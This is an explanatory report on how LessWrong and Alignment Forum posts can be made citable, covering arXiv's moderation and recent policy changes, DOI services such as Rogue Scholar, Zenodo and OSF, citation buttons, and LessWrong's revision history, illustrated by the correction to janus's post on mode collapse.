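Most of the discussion was about moderation and the effort of submitting posts. arXiv prefers papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system used in mathematics and computer science, while forum authors write in a web editor. One commenter had nearly finished a feature to export LessWrong posts as academic-looking PDFs, but had shelved it after hitting a technical problem. Several others asked for the feature, preferably with the LaTeX source so they could edit the text.

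Even with a better export tool, a post would still have to pass arXiv's moderators. arXiv does not peer-review papers, but volunteer experts look at each one before it appears and can decline it for lacking originality, significance or scholarly form. arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* require submissions to be "refereeable". *Policies for specific content types* lists what arXiv normally refuses, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work. Research agendas and brief notes are common on the Alignment Forum, so arXiv would refuse many of its posts for their type alone.

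One commenter said that arXiv's moderators took weeks, gave no reasons, allowed no appeal and disliked independent researchers. David Manheim, who had uploaded papers without an affiliation, replied that he had never had such trouble. arXiv's current policy allows appeals, but arXiv gives no feedback with the decision and may first require the author to get the paper accepted by a conventional journal.

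### Five attempts

The comments contain enough detail to compare five works. The hours are mostly their authors' estimates.

| Work | Effort on the original | Effort on the conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 of discussion | About 100 hours | On arXiv; 57 citations by August 2022 |
| Summary of a project on modelling AI risk | 1,000 to 3,000 hours | A few dozen hours and about $2,000 of editing | On arXiv |
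| Issa Rice's post on agent foundations | Under 20 hours | 89 logged hours, plus 20 to 60 by Manheim | On arXiv |
| Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's analysis of grokking | Not given | A printed PDF, then a LaTeX version for about $200 | Rejected twice |
| Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI | Not given | Hired help with conversion scripts | Rejected; now on OSF, a general research repository |

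Manheim contributed to all three successes. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target, and Garrabrant's post classified the ways this happens. Manheim persuaded him to turn it into a joint paper, which also covered points where Manheim disagreed with the post. The paper had 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by the time of the thread. Manheim thought the exposure was well worth the work.

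Rice's post was about the reasons for working on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act. The 20-hour figure covers only the writing, since Rice had done most of the reading and thinking for another project. Manheim thought the added text, figures and citations improved the paper. He did not think the more scholarly style or the time spent on LaTeX's margins and diagrams did. When he reported on the paper in 2022, the year after it was posted, Google showed no citations to it yet.

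Nanda and Lieberum had studied grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule behind them. Nanda first printed the post to a PDF and uploaded it. arXiv replied that it did not accept the content type "Blog post". Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who leads the Center for AI Safety, blamed the formatting. He said that the arXiv moderator Tom Dietterich had apparently been impressed by the content. Nanda then submitted a properly typeset LaTeX version, which arXiv also rejected, this time without explanation. Nanda called that fair, given how many papers arXiv must receive, but he counted it against the claim that uploading was easy.

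The research did reach arXiv a few months later, in January 2023, when Nanda, Lieberum and three co-authors posted *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it that year. It was a new paper that developed the post's analysis, with a different title and more authors, so citations to the post will probably not count towards it.

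Byrnes also received no explanation. He suggested three possible causes: the single-column layout, the casual tone with its funny pictures, and a subject with little mathematics and an unusual mix of disciplines. Calling the series an introduction may also have counted against it, because arXiv's list of content types says that it accepts books that report research but generally not textbooks.

Five cases from one comment thread are too few to estimate an acceptance rate, but they count against the popular theory that acceptance depends on using LaTeX. arXiv accepted the modelling project's summary, which was written without LaTeX and used screenshots for diagrams. It also accepted another commenter's Word document, which was formatted to look like a LaTeX paper. The moderators did not consistently select the best work. They accepted a paper by Manheim that he later called poorly researched,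 and rejected an analysis that soon became a conference paper.

### Fifteen minutes or 300 hours

David Holmes, a mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv, wrote in the thread that submitting a paper generally took him less than 15 minutes. Hendrycks suggested as a rule of thumb that a post should probably stay off arXiv unless its content took more than 300 hours to create.

Holmes was timing the upload of a finished paper, written in LaTeX for other mathematicians. He has an established account in a section where moderators know what to expect, but he had never posted in computer science. Hendrycks was estimating the research needed for a paper that computer science moderators would welcome. He said the moderators had warned some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, even if it followed the format well.

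Forum authors usually do most of their work between these two stages, turning the post into a paper, which is how Rice spent the 89 hours. JanB's claim that a PDF can be enough applies to posts that already look like papers. JanB later defended it on that basis, arguing that such posts are not vanishingly rare among those that belong on arXiv.

Hendrycks's threshold is also higher than the one arXiv applied. Rice's paper took perhaps 170 hours, including Manheim's share and the conversion, and arXiv accepted it. Hendrycks was partly describing how he thought the community should behave. He worried that many half-formed ideas would annoy the moderators, who might then be stricter with all alignment papers.

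### What an arXiv version adds

arXiv registers a DOI for every paper with DataCite, at no cost to the author. The DOI stays the same when the author posts a new version. Like the bare arXiv number, it leads to the latest version, so a reference to an exact wording needs the version number as well.

Authors cannot remove a public version, according to arXiv's *Submission Version Availability*, so they have to correct errors by adding a new version. arXiv lets authors replace a paper as often as they like up to version 5, and once a week after that. This limit is generous for a paper but would restrict someone who corrects a post several times in its first few days.

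Authors can also withdraw a paper. arXiv then adds a version that gives the reason and has no text to download, while the earlier versions stay available in the paper's history. A reader who follows the DOI of a withdrawn paper first sees the withdrawal notice and has to open an older version to check what the citing author read. The licence that submitters grant arXiv is irrevocable, and arXiv considers complete removal only if the submitter had no legal right to grant it.

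A paper's permanence on arXiv depends on arXiv surviving. On 1 July 2026, arXiv left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and became an independent nonprofit. Earlier that year, it signed agreements with two outside digital preservation services, according to its *latest news* page, so its papers no longer depend on its own storage alone.

### What stays behind on the forum

Uploading a post to arXiv leaves out its comments, which for some authors are much of the reason to publish on a forum. A commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post that urged researchers to write for academic readers, had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong. The commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas discussion of a post is public and much faster. The comments on "Your posts should be on arXiv" contain nearly all the evidence on whether the post's advice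 works, and a PDF made on the first day would have had none of that evidence.

arXiv does have a formal substitute. It accepts short papers that comment on another paper, and replies from the original authors, but it moderates each one and allows a person only one comment per paper. Any further points have to go into new versions of that comment. With rare exceptions, the paper under discussion must also be on arXiv. A critic who wants to put a short response to a forum post on arXiv will therefore usually have to wait for the post's author to upload it first.

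The post and the paper can also come to differ. An author can correct a mistake in a forum post in a minute, and may not bother to prepare a new arXiv version. An author may also revise the paper after a referee's comments but not update the post. Garrabrant's post and his paper with Manheim differed from the start, because the paper added Manheim's views. A researcher who read the post but cites the paper because it looks more respectable may attribute to Garrabrant something that only the paper argues.

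Authors can easily limit confusion between the post and the arXiv version. They can use arXiv's free-text comments field to describe how versions differ and to give the address of the original post. They can also add a note at the top of the post that gives the arXiv number and identifies the more recent text. Readers should cite the version they used.

If an author submits a series of posts, arXiv's moderators may ask the author to combine closely related ones into one paper or file them as versions of a single paper. Someone citing the fourth post would then have to cite a chapter or a version number.

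### Peer review for position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing work, and a position paper argues for a view. HKUST Library noted that moderators had previously accepted both at their discretion. Authors must now supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject submissions without it.

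The rule is narrower than some early coverage suggested. 404 Media corrected an article that gave the impression that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science paper still under review. arXiv still accepts ordinary research articles before peer review, so the rule does not affect a post that reports an experiment.

Conceptual posts are in a much worse position. Hendrycks had advised putting conceptual and philosophical work in cs.CY, the category for computers and society, and Rice's paper went there. The new rule covers cs.CY because it is part of the computer science section. Rice's paper set out why people work on agent foundations, which is close to both a review and a position paper, and a moderator today could well ask for proof of peer review. Garrabrant and Manheim's paper offered a new classification, so it has a better claim to be a research article. Much of the Alignment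 Forum's conceptual work falls somewhere between these two papers, and moderators decide whether the rule applies. Authors cannot avoid the rule by choosing a category outside computer science, because arXiv moves papers it considers misplaced.

arXiv's reason was volume. It said that papers had flooded in, and that language models had made them fast and easy to write, especially when they contained no new results. The increase was sharpest in computer science. Requiring outside peer review spares volunteer moderators from judging each survey or essay on its merits.

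Critics replied that many good surveys are too long for any journal or conference, so arXiv will no longer accept them. One suggested a separate category for unreviewed reviews and position papers, which would have kept them available but separate from research. The objection about length applies strongly to alignment, where influential conceptual reports such as Carlsmith's far exceed conference page limits. Shorter arguments can be submitted to the position paper tracks that some large machine learning conferences, including ICML, now have. But peer review usually takes months, and until it ends, the forum post may be the only public version anyone can cite.

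University libraries offer their own researchers another option. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit such papers there and receive a DOI immediately. Independent researchers, who write many of the forum's posts, need a repository that is open to everyone.

### Endorsement, language and AI-written text

arXiv has long required some new authors to find an endorser, an established author in the same field who vouches for them. In 2022 a university email address was often enough to avoid this, and JanB advised readers to use one if they could. That advice is out of date. Since 21 January 2026, an institutional address no longer qualifies a first-time author, and Jones (2026), who covered the change for *Science*, reported that all first-time posters now need an endorsement. People who have already posted in the same section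 of arXiv do not.

Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated, and mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to confirm that it suits the field, but they do not have to check whether it is correct.

An independent researcher objected in an *Open Letter* (2026) that the endorsement requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The researcher proposed letting authors without an endorser submit papers provisionally for arXiv's staff to review. By the researcher's account, arXiv did not address the argument and said it could not make exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation.

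Alignment researchers may find the endorsement rule easier to satisfy than most outsiders do, because many forum users have arXiv papers and JanB offered in the 2022 thread to endorse newcomers or find someone who would. The rule is harder to satisfy for people who post under a pseudonym or know nobody in the field.

The language rule matters less here, since nearly all posts on the two forums are in English. Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has required every paper to be in English or to include a full English translation. Toni Feder reported in *Physics Today* that the availability of free translation software was the deciding factor. The mathematician Najib Idrissi called the policy a soft ban on publishing science in other languages and criticised arXiv for dismissing concerns about translation quality.

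A clarification in May 2026 more directly affects anyone converting a post. Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for one year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and leftover remarks from the model to its user. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026).

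arXiv does allow authors to use AI tools, provided that they report any significant use, and conversion is an obvious job for them. A language model can do much of the typesetting that took Rice days and cost Nanda $200. But the model also has to turn the post's links into a reference list. It may invent some of the details, and the author is responsible for every entry. Checking them by hand is tedious, but much less costly than a year's ban.

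### Two submissions a month

arXiv's latest change, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new papers per calendar month, in addition to an existing limit of three submissions in progress at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the new limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. 闻乐 (2026) reported in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that submissions to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, grew more than sixfold over the same two years.

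According to a summary of the terms by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, rejected submissions count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not. Two attempts like Nanda's in the same month would therefore use up the allowance. An author with ten suitable posts would need at least five months to upload them, and longer if arXiv rejected any. Sharing the submissions among co-authors would help, but arXiv has complained about "salami papers", in which authors divide one piece of research into several small papers. A series of short posts uploaded separately could easily look like that. Combining them into one longer paper uses a single submission and gives the moderators less reason to object.

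arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Moderators therefore have at least as many papers to screen as before, and little reason to be more patient with one that looks like a blog post.

The limit also rules out the most ambitious idea in the 2022 thread. Several commenters wanted a central service that would choose the best posts, contact their authors, convert the text and submit it. A service working from one account could now submit no more than 24 papers a year. Holmes had also warned that arXiv probably moderates papers more heavily when someone submits them on another person's behalf. The service could still convert the posts and leave each author to upload the result, but every author new to arXiv would then need an endorser.

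## Giving posts a DOI or a citation tool

Authors can get a DOI without going through arXiv. Byrnes put his series on OSF after arXiv rejected it, and Rogue Scholar registers DOIs for every post on the science blogs it accepts. LessWrong users have mostly asked for something simpler, a button that generates a citation.

### How Rogue Scholar handles a post

Martin Fenner launched Rogue Scholar, an archive run by his organisation Front Matter, in April 2023. It began registering DOIs and storing full text that July. By the end of May 2026 it held 50,000 posts from 192 blogs, according to Front Matter's *Rogue Scholar has now archived 50,000 science blog posts* (2026).

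A blog's owner fills in a form once to join Rogue Scholar, which then collects each new post from the blog's feed. The feed has to contain the full text of each post so that Rogue Scholar can archive it. Rogue Scholar stores the text, makes it searchable and registers a DOI for the post. Since late 2023, the Internet Archive has also kept copies through its paid Archive-It service. According to Rogue Scholar's documentation, owners can limit DOI registration to posts with a particular tag.

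Even Crossref uses Rogue Scholar for its blog. According to Crossref's *Scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus* (2025), its staff first registered posts by hand, uploading a file for each one, which was slow and error-prone. Crossref also requires its members to make their best efforts to have an outside archive preserve their content. Joining Rogue Scholar solved both the registration and archiving problems. Crossref built a new feed that gives each post's proposed DOI, full text, and authors with their ORCID iDs (persistent identifiers for people). The DOI leads to the post on Crossref's website, and the full text is also available on Rogue Scholar.

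A Rogue Scholar DOI ends in two check digits, which work much like those in an international bank account number. In 10.53731/6kfyy-nq280, the check digits are 80. The eight characters before them each stand for a value from 0 to 31, and together they are the base-32 form of 227095303906. Putting the check digits at the end of that number gives 22709530390680, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The DOI of Crossref's post, 10.64000/552ec-b8g03, passes the same test. Because 97 is prime, the test catches any single wrong character among the eight and any swap of two neighbouring ones. A LessWrong ID has no check digits, so software cannot tell a mistyped ID from the ID of a deleted post.

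Some blogs use readable DOIs instead. The SIGCSE journal club, a reading group on computing education, gives its posts DOIs such as 10.59350/sigcse.3020, which ends with the post's number on the club's site. A forum could build DOIs from its post IDs in the same way. But DOIs are case-insensitive and LessWrong's post IDs are not, so readers couldn't reliably work out a LessWrong post's address from its DOI.

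### Whether a forum could join

The licence is the main obstacle. Rogue Scholar accepts only blogs that publish under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy and adapt a text, even commercially, if they credit the author. LessWrong does not appear to put posts under CC BY by default. It could ask for the licence on new posts, as the EA Forum has done since December 2022. For older posts it would need each author's permission, and authors who left years ago may never answer.

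Rogue Scholar has also become more selective. On 21 May, Front Matter's *Changes in the Rogue Scholar blog submission workflow* (2026) set out two new conditions. A blog must have published at least six posts over at least six months, and human scholars must have written and approved all of its content. Front Matter now also announces each application to Rogue Scholar's online community, which has two weeks to ask questions.

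LessWrong and the Alignment Forum easily meet the first condition. The second is harder for a site with thousands of authors, because its administrators cannot vouch for every post as the owner of a personal blog can. Rogue Scholar's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows AI tools as an aid but excludes posts that are mainly AI-generated. LessWrong's editor now lets users insert labelled blocks of text written by a named AI model, and a post that consists largely of such blocks would break this rule. A pseudonymous author might also have trouble showing that they are a scholar.

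Rogue Scholar accepts blogs about any form of scholarship. The Alignment Forum would meet this subject rule, but LessWrong's fiction and meetup announcements would not.

Rogue Scholar accepts blogs with several authors. Crossref's blog has many, and Peter Suber and several colleagues wrote the largest blog in the archive, *Open Access News*. That blog stopped in 2010 and has 16,463 posts in Rogue Scholar, so the service can also take in a large back catalogue. But adding all of LessWrong, roughly 100,000 posts, would triple the size of an archive that costs about €4,000 a year to run and depends on unpaid work. Front Matter already warns that it cannot accept every blog because of the cost.

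Rogue Scholar would be much more likely to accept a small feed. LessWrong could create a tag for Alignment Forum posts whose authors agree to the licence and confirm that they wrote the text, then offer Rogue Scholar only those posts. This would settle the licence and authorship questions for each post and exclude posts that nobody wants to cite.

No AI alignment blog is known to take part in Rogue Scholar. The blogs that joined in spring 2026 cover subjects such as soil science, analytical chemistry and computational literary studies. One of them is on Substack, a newsletter platform that many alignment researchers also use. A researcher who publishes on a personal blog and reposts to LessWrong could therefore apply without the forum's involvement. The DOI would lead to the blog's copy, and the researcher could add a note at the top of the LessWrong post asking readers to cite that copy.

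### Depositing a copy on Zenodo or OSF

Peaceful Science, a forum about science and religion founded by the computational biologist S. Joshua Swamidass, took a more selective approach years earlier. In July 2018, Swamidass (2018) announced that key posts from its forum and blog would get DOIs through Zenodo, a free research repository run by CERN. Users could ask him for a DOI for a particular thread, and he would try to help where it made sense. Zenodo lists the deposits on a page for the Peaceful Science community.

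Peaceful Science assigns a DOI only when someone asks for one, so it avoids having to pick out the scholarly posts among thousands of others, a problem that worried the EA Forum's developers. This arrangement also needs no software from the forum, only a person willing to make the deposits.

Authors can get a DOI for their own post by uploading it as a file to Zenodo and entering the title, authors, date and licence. Zenodo stores the file and registers the DOI with DataCite. The DOI links to Zenodo's copy, so it still works if the forum closes. Anyone depositing a whole thread should ask the people who wrote the replies for permission, because the replies belong to them.

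Zenodo and OSF both let an author add a revised version, but their DOIs work differently.

| Where the DOI comes from | Where it leads | What happens when the author revises the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue Scholar | The live post on the blog | The DOI stays the same and leads to the new text |
| Zenodo | Zenodo's stored file | The new version gets its own DOI, and a further DOI covers all versions and leads to the latest |
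| OSF, as a preprint | OSF's stored file | The new version gets its own DOI, which ends in "_v2", "_v3" and so on |
| OSF, as a project | The project's page | The DOI stays the same, and the files on the page can change |

Zenodo's system is the most useful of these for an author who expects to revise a post. A critic can cite the exact version that contains a mistake, and a textbook can cite the DOI that always leads to the latest version. But on both Zenodo and OSF, the author has to upload each revision. If the author corrects the forum post and forgets to update the deposit, anyone who follows the DOI will find the uncorrected text.

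### What LessWrong has considered

The shelved PDF export from the 2022 discussion of "Your posts should be on arXiv" would have used Pandoc, a free document converter, to turn each post into TeX, the typesetting system behind LaTeX. The result would then have needed some adjustments by hand. The developer offered to finish the export if enough people wanted it. One user later asked when that might happen, apparently without getting an answer.

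Another participant had already written a short Python script for the same purpose. It fetched a post's text from LessWrong and used Pandoc to make a PDF. The participant had used it fairly regularly for about six months, found it good enough for reading on paper, and shared the code.

Such a script should be easier to write now. LessWrong's 2026 documentation describes an interface that returns any post in Markdown, a plain-text format that Pandoc reads directly. An author could turn that file into a PDF for Zenodo, OSF or Semantic Scholar, which needs a PDF to add a post. The conversion does not produce a reference list, so the author would still have to write one for links that should count as citations.

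Yalvacer raised the subject again in a thread that dates from after January 2023, since it mentions the replies to *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*. Yalvacer wanted a tool that produces BibTeX references and argued that the lack of one partly explains why reports for policymakers largely ignore research on the two forums. Yalvacer did not think most AI posts belonged in such reports, but pointed out that many of those that did were not available anywhere easier to cite.

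The research consultant who commented on JanB's post pointed to poor indexing instead, which a citation button would not fix. But if everyone citing a post copied the same author name and title from the button, Google Scholar would be less likely to split the post's citations among several records, a benefit the thread did not discuss.

The person who wrote the 2023 request evidently took part in the thread, as did someone who could accept changes to LessWrong's code. The second person thought a citation tool could go in the menu on each post, along with a good PDF export, and offered to review and accept the code if somebody else wrote it, but did not know how to get DOIs or whether they mattered.

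In another reply, a commenter doubted that they did. The commenter argued that a BibTeX entry with the title, link and authors would be enough, though usernames in the author field would be awkward and hard to fix. LessWrong could reduce that problem by letting users enter a separate name for citations, which they could leave blank to stay pseudonymous. Citations of authors who have left the site would still show usernames, but readers could at least match these to the page.

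There is no sign that anyone has written the tool. LessWrong's documentation lists routes for reading posts, comments, users and tags, but none that returns a reference.

### The buttons on MathOverflow and nLab

MathOverflow has a "cite" link under every question and answer. It opens a BibTeX entry containing the author's username and profile address, along with the post's address and the date of the version. Readers can follow the profile link to find out who the author is, if the author has chosen to say, so the reference is usable without the author's legal name.

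nLab, a collaborative wiki on mathematics, physics and philosophy, handles authorship in another way. The citation page for nLab's *Liran Shaul*, an entry on a mathematician, names "nLab authors" as the author, which suits a page that anybody can edit. The reference also contains a link to the numbered revision, in this case Revision 2. The main address leads to the current page, and the revision link leads to the text that the citing author read.

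LessWrong could combine the two, since its posts have named authors like MathOverflow's and stored revisions like nLab's. An entry for JanB's post might look like this:

```
@misc{janb2022posts,
  author       = {{JanB}},
  title        = {Your posts should be on {arXiv}},
  howpublished = {LessWrong},
  year         = 2022,
  month        = aug,
  url          = {full address, with the 17-character ID},
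  note         = {revision number or date; date of reading}
}
```

The double braces around the name keep a username that contains a space together. Without them, BibTeX would treat the last word as a surname, and a bibliography would list "nLab authors" as "authors, nLab". Many bibliography styles put titles in lower case, and the braces around "arXiv" keep its capital letter.

### What a DOI adds, and what it costs

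The reply that dismissed DOIs was right that the person writing the reference does not need one. A full URL and a date are enough for a reader to find the post today, and the forum can provide both for free. Google Scholar does not require a DOI either.

The advantages of a DOI come later and mostly go to other people. A post with a DOI should enter OpenAlex automatically, and databases can then match citations to it without relying on a username and title. A DOI can also keep working after a change of domain, if someone keeps its record up to date.

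The Digital Preservation Coalition, which advises archives and libraries, cautions that a persistent identifier needs lasting services to support it as well as a unique string of characters. A stable address with good metadata is therefore better than a DOI that nobody maintains.

The money involved is modest. Rogue Scholar once charged grant-funded projects a one-time fee of $150 and is now free for all blogs. It adds about 180 posts a month, so its yearly running costs are less than €2 per new post, including hosting and outside archiving but not unpaid labour. To register its own DOIs, a forum could join Crossref, which charges for membership and for each registration. Crossref's board decided in July 2026 to lower the registration fees from 2027. The greater demand would be on developers' time, first to build the system and then to keep the records accurate.

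For LessWrong, a citation button and the metadata tags that Google Scholar reads would help the most posts for the least work. DOIs make more sense for the few posts that researchers cite often, and a post's author can already get one from Zenodo or OSF in an afternoon.

### DOIs in the new alignment venues

Alignment researchers have also begun to build journals that do some of this work for authors. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) described the first, a conference publication, as a bridge between the Alignment Forum and academia. Its first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear. For the second issue, they promised that Google Scholar would index every accepted paper, and offered to convert posts written in the Alignment Forum's format with almost no effort from the author. Their plans do not include DOIs, but the *Proceedings*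 is non-archival, so authors may publish the same work elsewhere and might still get a DOI from another journal.

Its successor, the *Alignment Journal*, does intend to assign them. *An alignment journal: features and policies*, from April 2026, committed the journal to providing DOIs for articles, persistent identifiers for researchers and a serial number for the journal, with articles published under a CC BY licence. Later that year, *The Alignment Journal: organization, personnel, and scope* reported that the managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, had begun inviting papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Each published article is to be a permanent, unchanging version of record.

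Authors cannot submit a forum post directly to the *Alignment Journal*. They must first put their paper on one of five preprint servers, including arXiv and PhilPapers, an archive for philosophy. Because arXiv now requires proof of peer review before it accepts a position paper, this rule could have blocked conceptual work in computer science. The editors therefore make an exception for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow. If the *Journal* then accepts the paper, its author has the proof that arXiv requires.

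The exception will help only some of the writers arXiv turns away. The *Journal* rejects without review any research agenda or position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and any survey that does not synthesise its material in depth. It is also unlikely to consider papers on AI governance for now. Many good forum posts are too short, too tentative or outside its scope. For those, depositing the post in a repository is still the easiest way to get a DOI.

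## Edits, versions and deletions on LessWrong

Most citations to forum posts lead to the live page, which its author can edit or remove at any time. LessWrong has had a revision system since 2019 so, contrary to common belief, an edit there does not erase the earlier text, though readers can see only part of what the site stores.

### The revision system of 2019

LessWrong built the system because MIRI had just issued new editions of *Map and Territory* and *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, two books that collect Yudkowsky's early posts, and the LessWrong team wanted the posts on the site to match. But many comments under those posts pointed out problems that the new editions had fixed, or discussed wording that had since changed. If the team had simply replaced the text, readers would have found objections to sentences that were no longer there.

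Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, announced a solution on 26 February 2019, according to GreaterWrong's list of posts for that day. The site would keep the past versions of every post in the two books. A history icon next to a post's date opened a list of all the post's versions since publication, at first only on desktop computers. The site also marked comments that people had written on an older version.

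Habryka based the system on semantic versioning, a convention for numbering software releases. In a version number such as 2.1.3, programmers raise the first number only for a change that will break other people's programs. Similarly, an edit to a LessWrong post can disrupt the discussion under it.

| Grade | What the author has done | Effect on comments and links |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Changed the text so much that old comments may no longer apply | The site marks the old comments as outdated |
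| Minor | Added something significant that readers should hear about | Old comments and links still make sense |
| Patch | Fixed a typo or something equally small | Nobody needs a notification, and a link to a specific version still shows the original |

Habryka planned to open the system to all authors soon, so that anyone could link to the current version of a post and know the linked text would never change. He also hoped to notify subscribers of major new versions and to make it harder for authors to overwrite a post by mistake. The aim was for posts to last longer and work more like wiki pages.

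### What the history leaves out

Habryka told a reader that the history would not show every edit by default, and that authors had to tick an option when they had made significant changes. A post with no history icon may therefore have changed many times.

LessWrong probably stores much more than the icon shows. For a link to a specific version to keep showing the original text after a typo fix, the database must keep that text. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the site also stores revisions while authors are drafting, and anyone who loses text should ask the team for help. An author can probably recover last year's wording, but a reader can see it only if the author ticked the option.

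The progress of the plan for fixed links is less clear. LessWrong's documentation for programmers lists no way to fetch a past revision, so a program that fetches a post by its ID will probably get the current text. On the website, readers can test a link by opening an old version from the history icon, copying its address and pasting it into a private browser window, where they are not signed in. If the old text appears, the address is good enough to cite.

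The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's database and code, so an edit changes the post on both sites. The edit history should also be available on both, but LessWrong is the better place to look because Habryka announced the feature for that site.

Both authors and moderators can edit a post. Moderators usually do so to fix broken formatting or bad typos, and they usually leave a comment noting the edit. A difference between two copies of a post is therefore weak evidence that the author changed their mind.

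### A correction to a post on mode collapse

In November 2022, a researcher who writes as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post compared OpenAI's davinci, a language model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it gave nearly the same answer every time, often putting more than 99% probability on the next word. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it was strongly biased toward 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight bias toward 42. janus called this loss of variety mode collapse and attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode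 collapse due to RLHF".

Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title and added a correction at the top, but left the rest of the post unchanged. In the correction, janus asks readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever RLHF appears as the model's training method, and apologizes for helping to spread a mistake that many other people had also made.

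janus announced the change in a separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so that more people would notice. Conjecture's review of its first eight months, dated 23 November 2022, links to that announcement. The correction therefore probably appeared within about two weeks of the original, unless Conjecture added the link later.

Because janus did not edit the body, it still describes text-davinci-002 as trained with RLHF. It also still includes a question about why RLHF made the model's random numbers so biased. Someone could quote that passage word for word and mislead readers, who would not see the correction several screens above it.

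The correction soon became incomplete. A commenter on the announcement reported that OpenAI had described the method as supervised fine-tuning. The model had learned to imitate text written by people and outputs from other models that human raters had given the top score. Another commenter asked Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, which models these were, and he answered that they were a mix of previously trained models. If some of them had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up its habits from them, and the original title would have been partly right. The correction at the top of the post includes none of this and still describes the method as unknown.

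### Where citations to the post now lead

Suppose a paper cited the post in its first week as evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse. The link still works, but it now leads to a page with a different title and a notice withdrawing the claim about this model's training. A reader can see what changed because janus gave the old title and left the original text below the notice. If janus had quietly rewritten the post, the reader would probably conclude that the paper had described it incorrectly.

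*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long paper on how to use language models safely, appeared in February 2023, after the correction. Its bibliography gives the post's new title, but the address in the same entry still ends in "mysteries-of-mode-collapse-due-to-rlhf". An attentive reader could work out from the mismatch that janus had retitled the post. The entry gives only the year, with no revision or date of reading, so it does not show which version the paper relied on.

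A full publication date would not have settled the matter either. Conjecture's copy of *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) has the date 8 November 2022 directly above a correction that janus wrote later. GreaterWrong's copy also includes the correction. A second copy protects against the loss of a post, but it doesn't preserve the earlier wording if someone keeps it up to date.

A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, cited janus more carefully. It reported experiments in which text-davinci-002 showed more mode collapse than a model trained with RLHF, and it attributed the information about training to the "edited introduction" of janus's post. Readers can tell from that phrase that the post has changed and which part to look at. A user in at least one later discussion was less careful and cited janus's post as evidence about RLHF, and someone else had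 to explain that the model in it had been trained differently.

arXiv's numbered versions avoid this confusion: when Song (2023) and three co-authors revised *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* in October 2025, the version from May 2023 kept its own number and date.

### How to cite a revision

Anyone citing a forum post can avoid most of this confusion by identifying which version they read. If the post has a history icon, the citation should give the version number or date listed there, and the version's own URL if readers can open it without signing in.

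If there is no icon, the best substitute is a dated snapshot from a web archive, made on the day of reading. The citation should then give both addresses, because the live page has the comments and any later corrections. Saving the Markdown text that LessWrong provides for each post is also useful, because it lets the citing author check later whether the passage has changed, though a private file proves little to anyone else.

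For janus's post, the entry could look like this, with the italics again marking what the citing author fills in:

> janus (8 November 2022). "Mysteries of mode collapse", first published as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Blog post, LessWrong. *Full address, including the post's ID.* Text with the correction at the top; *version number, or address of a dated snapshot*. Read on *day, month and year*.

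A historian who wants to discuss the original claim should put the old title first and look for a snapshot from before the correction. If a commenter criticised a passage that the author has since rewritten, the citation should identify the version the commenter was answering.

Quoting the important sentence in the paper takes little effort and keeps the wording available to readers even if every link fails. This matters most for claims that the post's author is likely to revise, such as forecasts, probability estimates and guesses about how a company trained its model.

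### Drafts, deletions and closed accounts

Editing a post leaves some text at its address, but if an author moves a published post back to drafts, the text disappears from public view. The author and LessWrong's moderators can still read it, though the moderators say they almost never look at drafts except to help with a technical problem. A reader who follows a citation to the post cannot read it and, unless the author has explained the withdrawal elsewhere, has no easy way to learn who removed it or why.

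LessWrong's FAQ does not cover whether authors can delete their posts outright, and one user has asked the team to add this. According to the FAQ, the team may decide in extremely severe cases that it cannot display something, and will then probably move the post to the author's drafts. This is much better for the record than deletion, since the author keeps the text and can publish it elsewhere. A public moderation log lists deletions and bans, and is worth checking when a cited item has gone missing.

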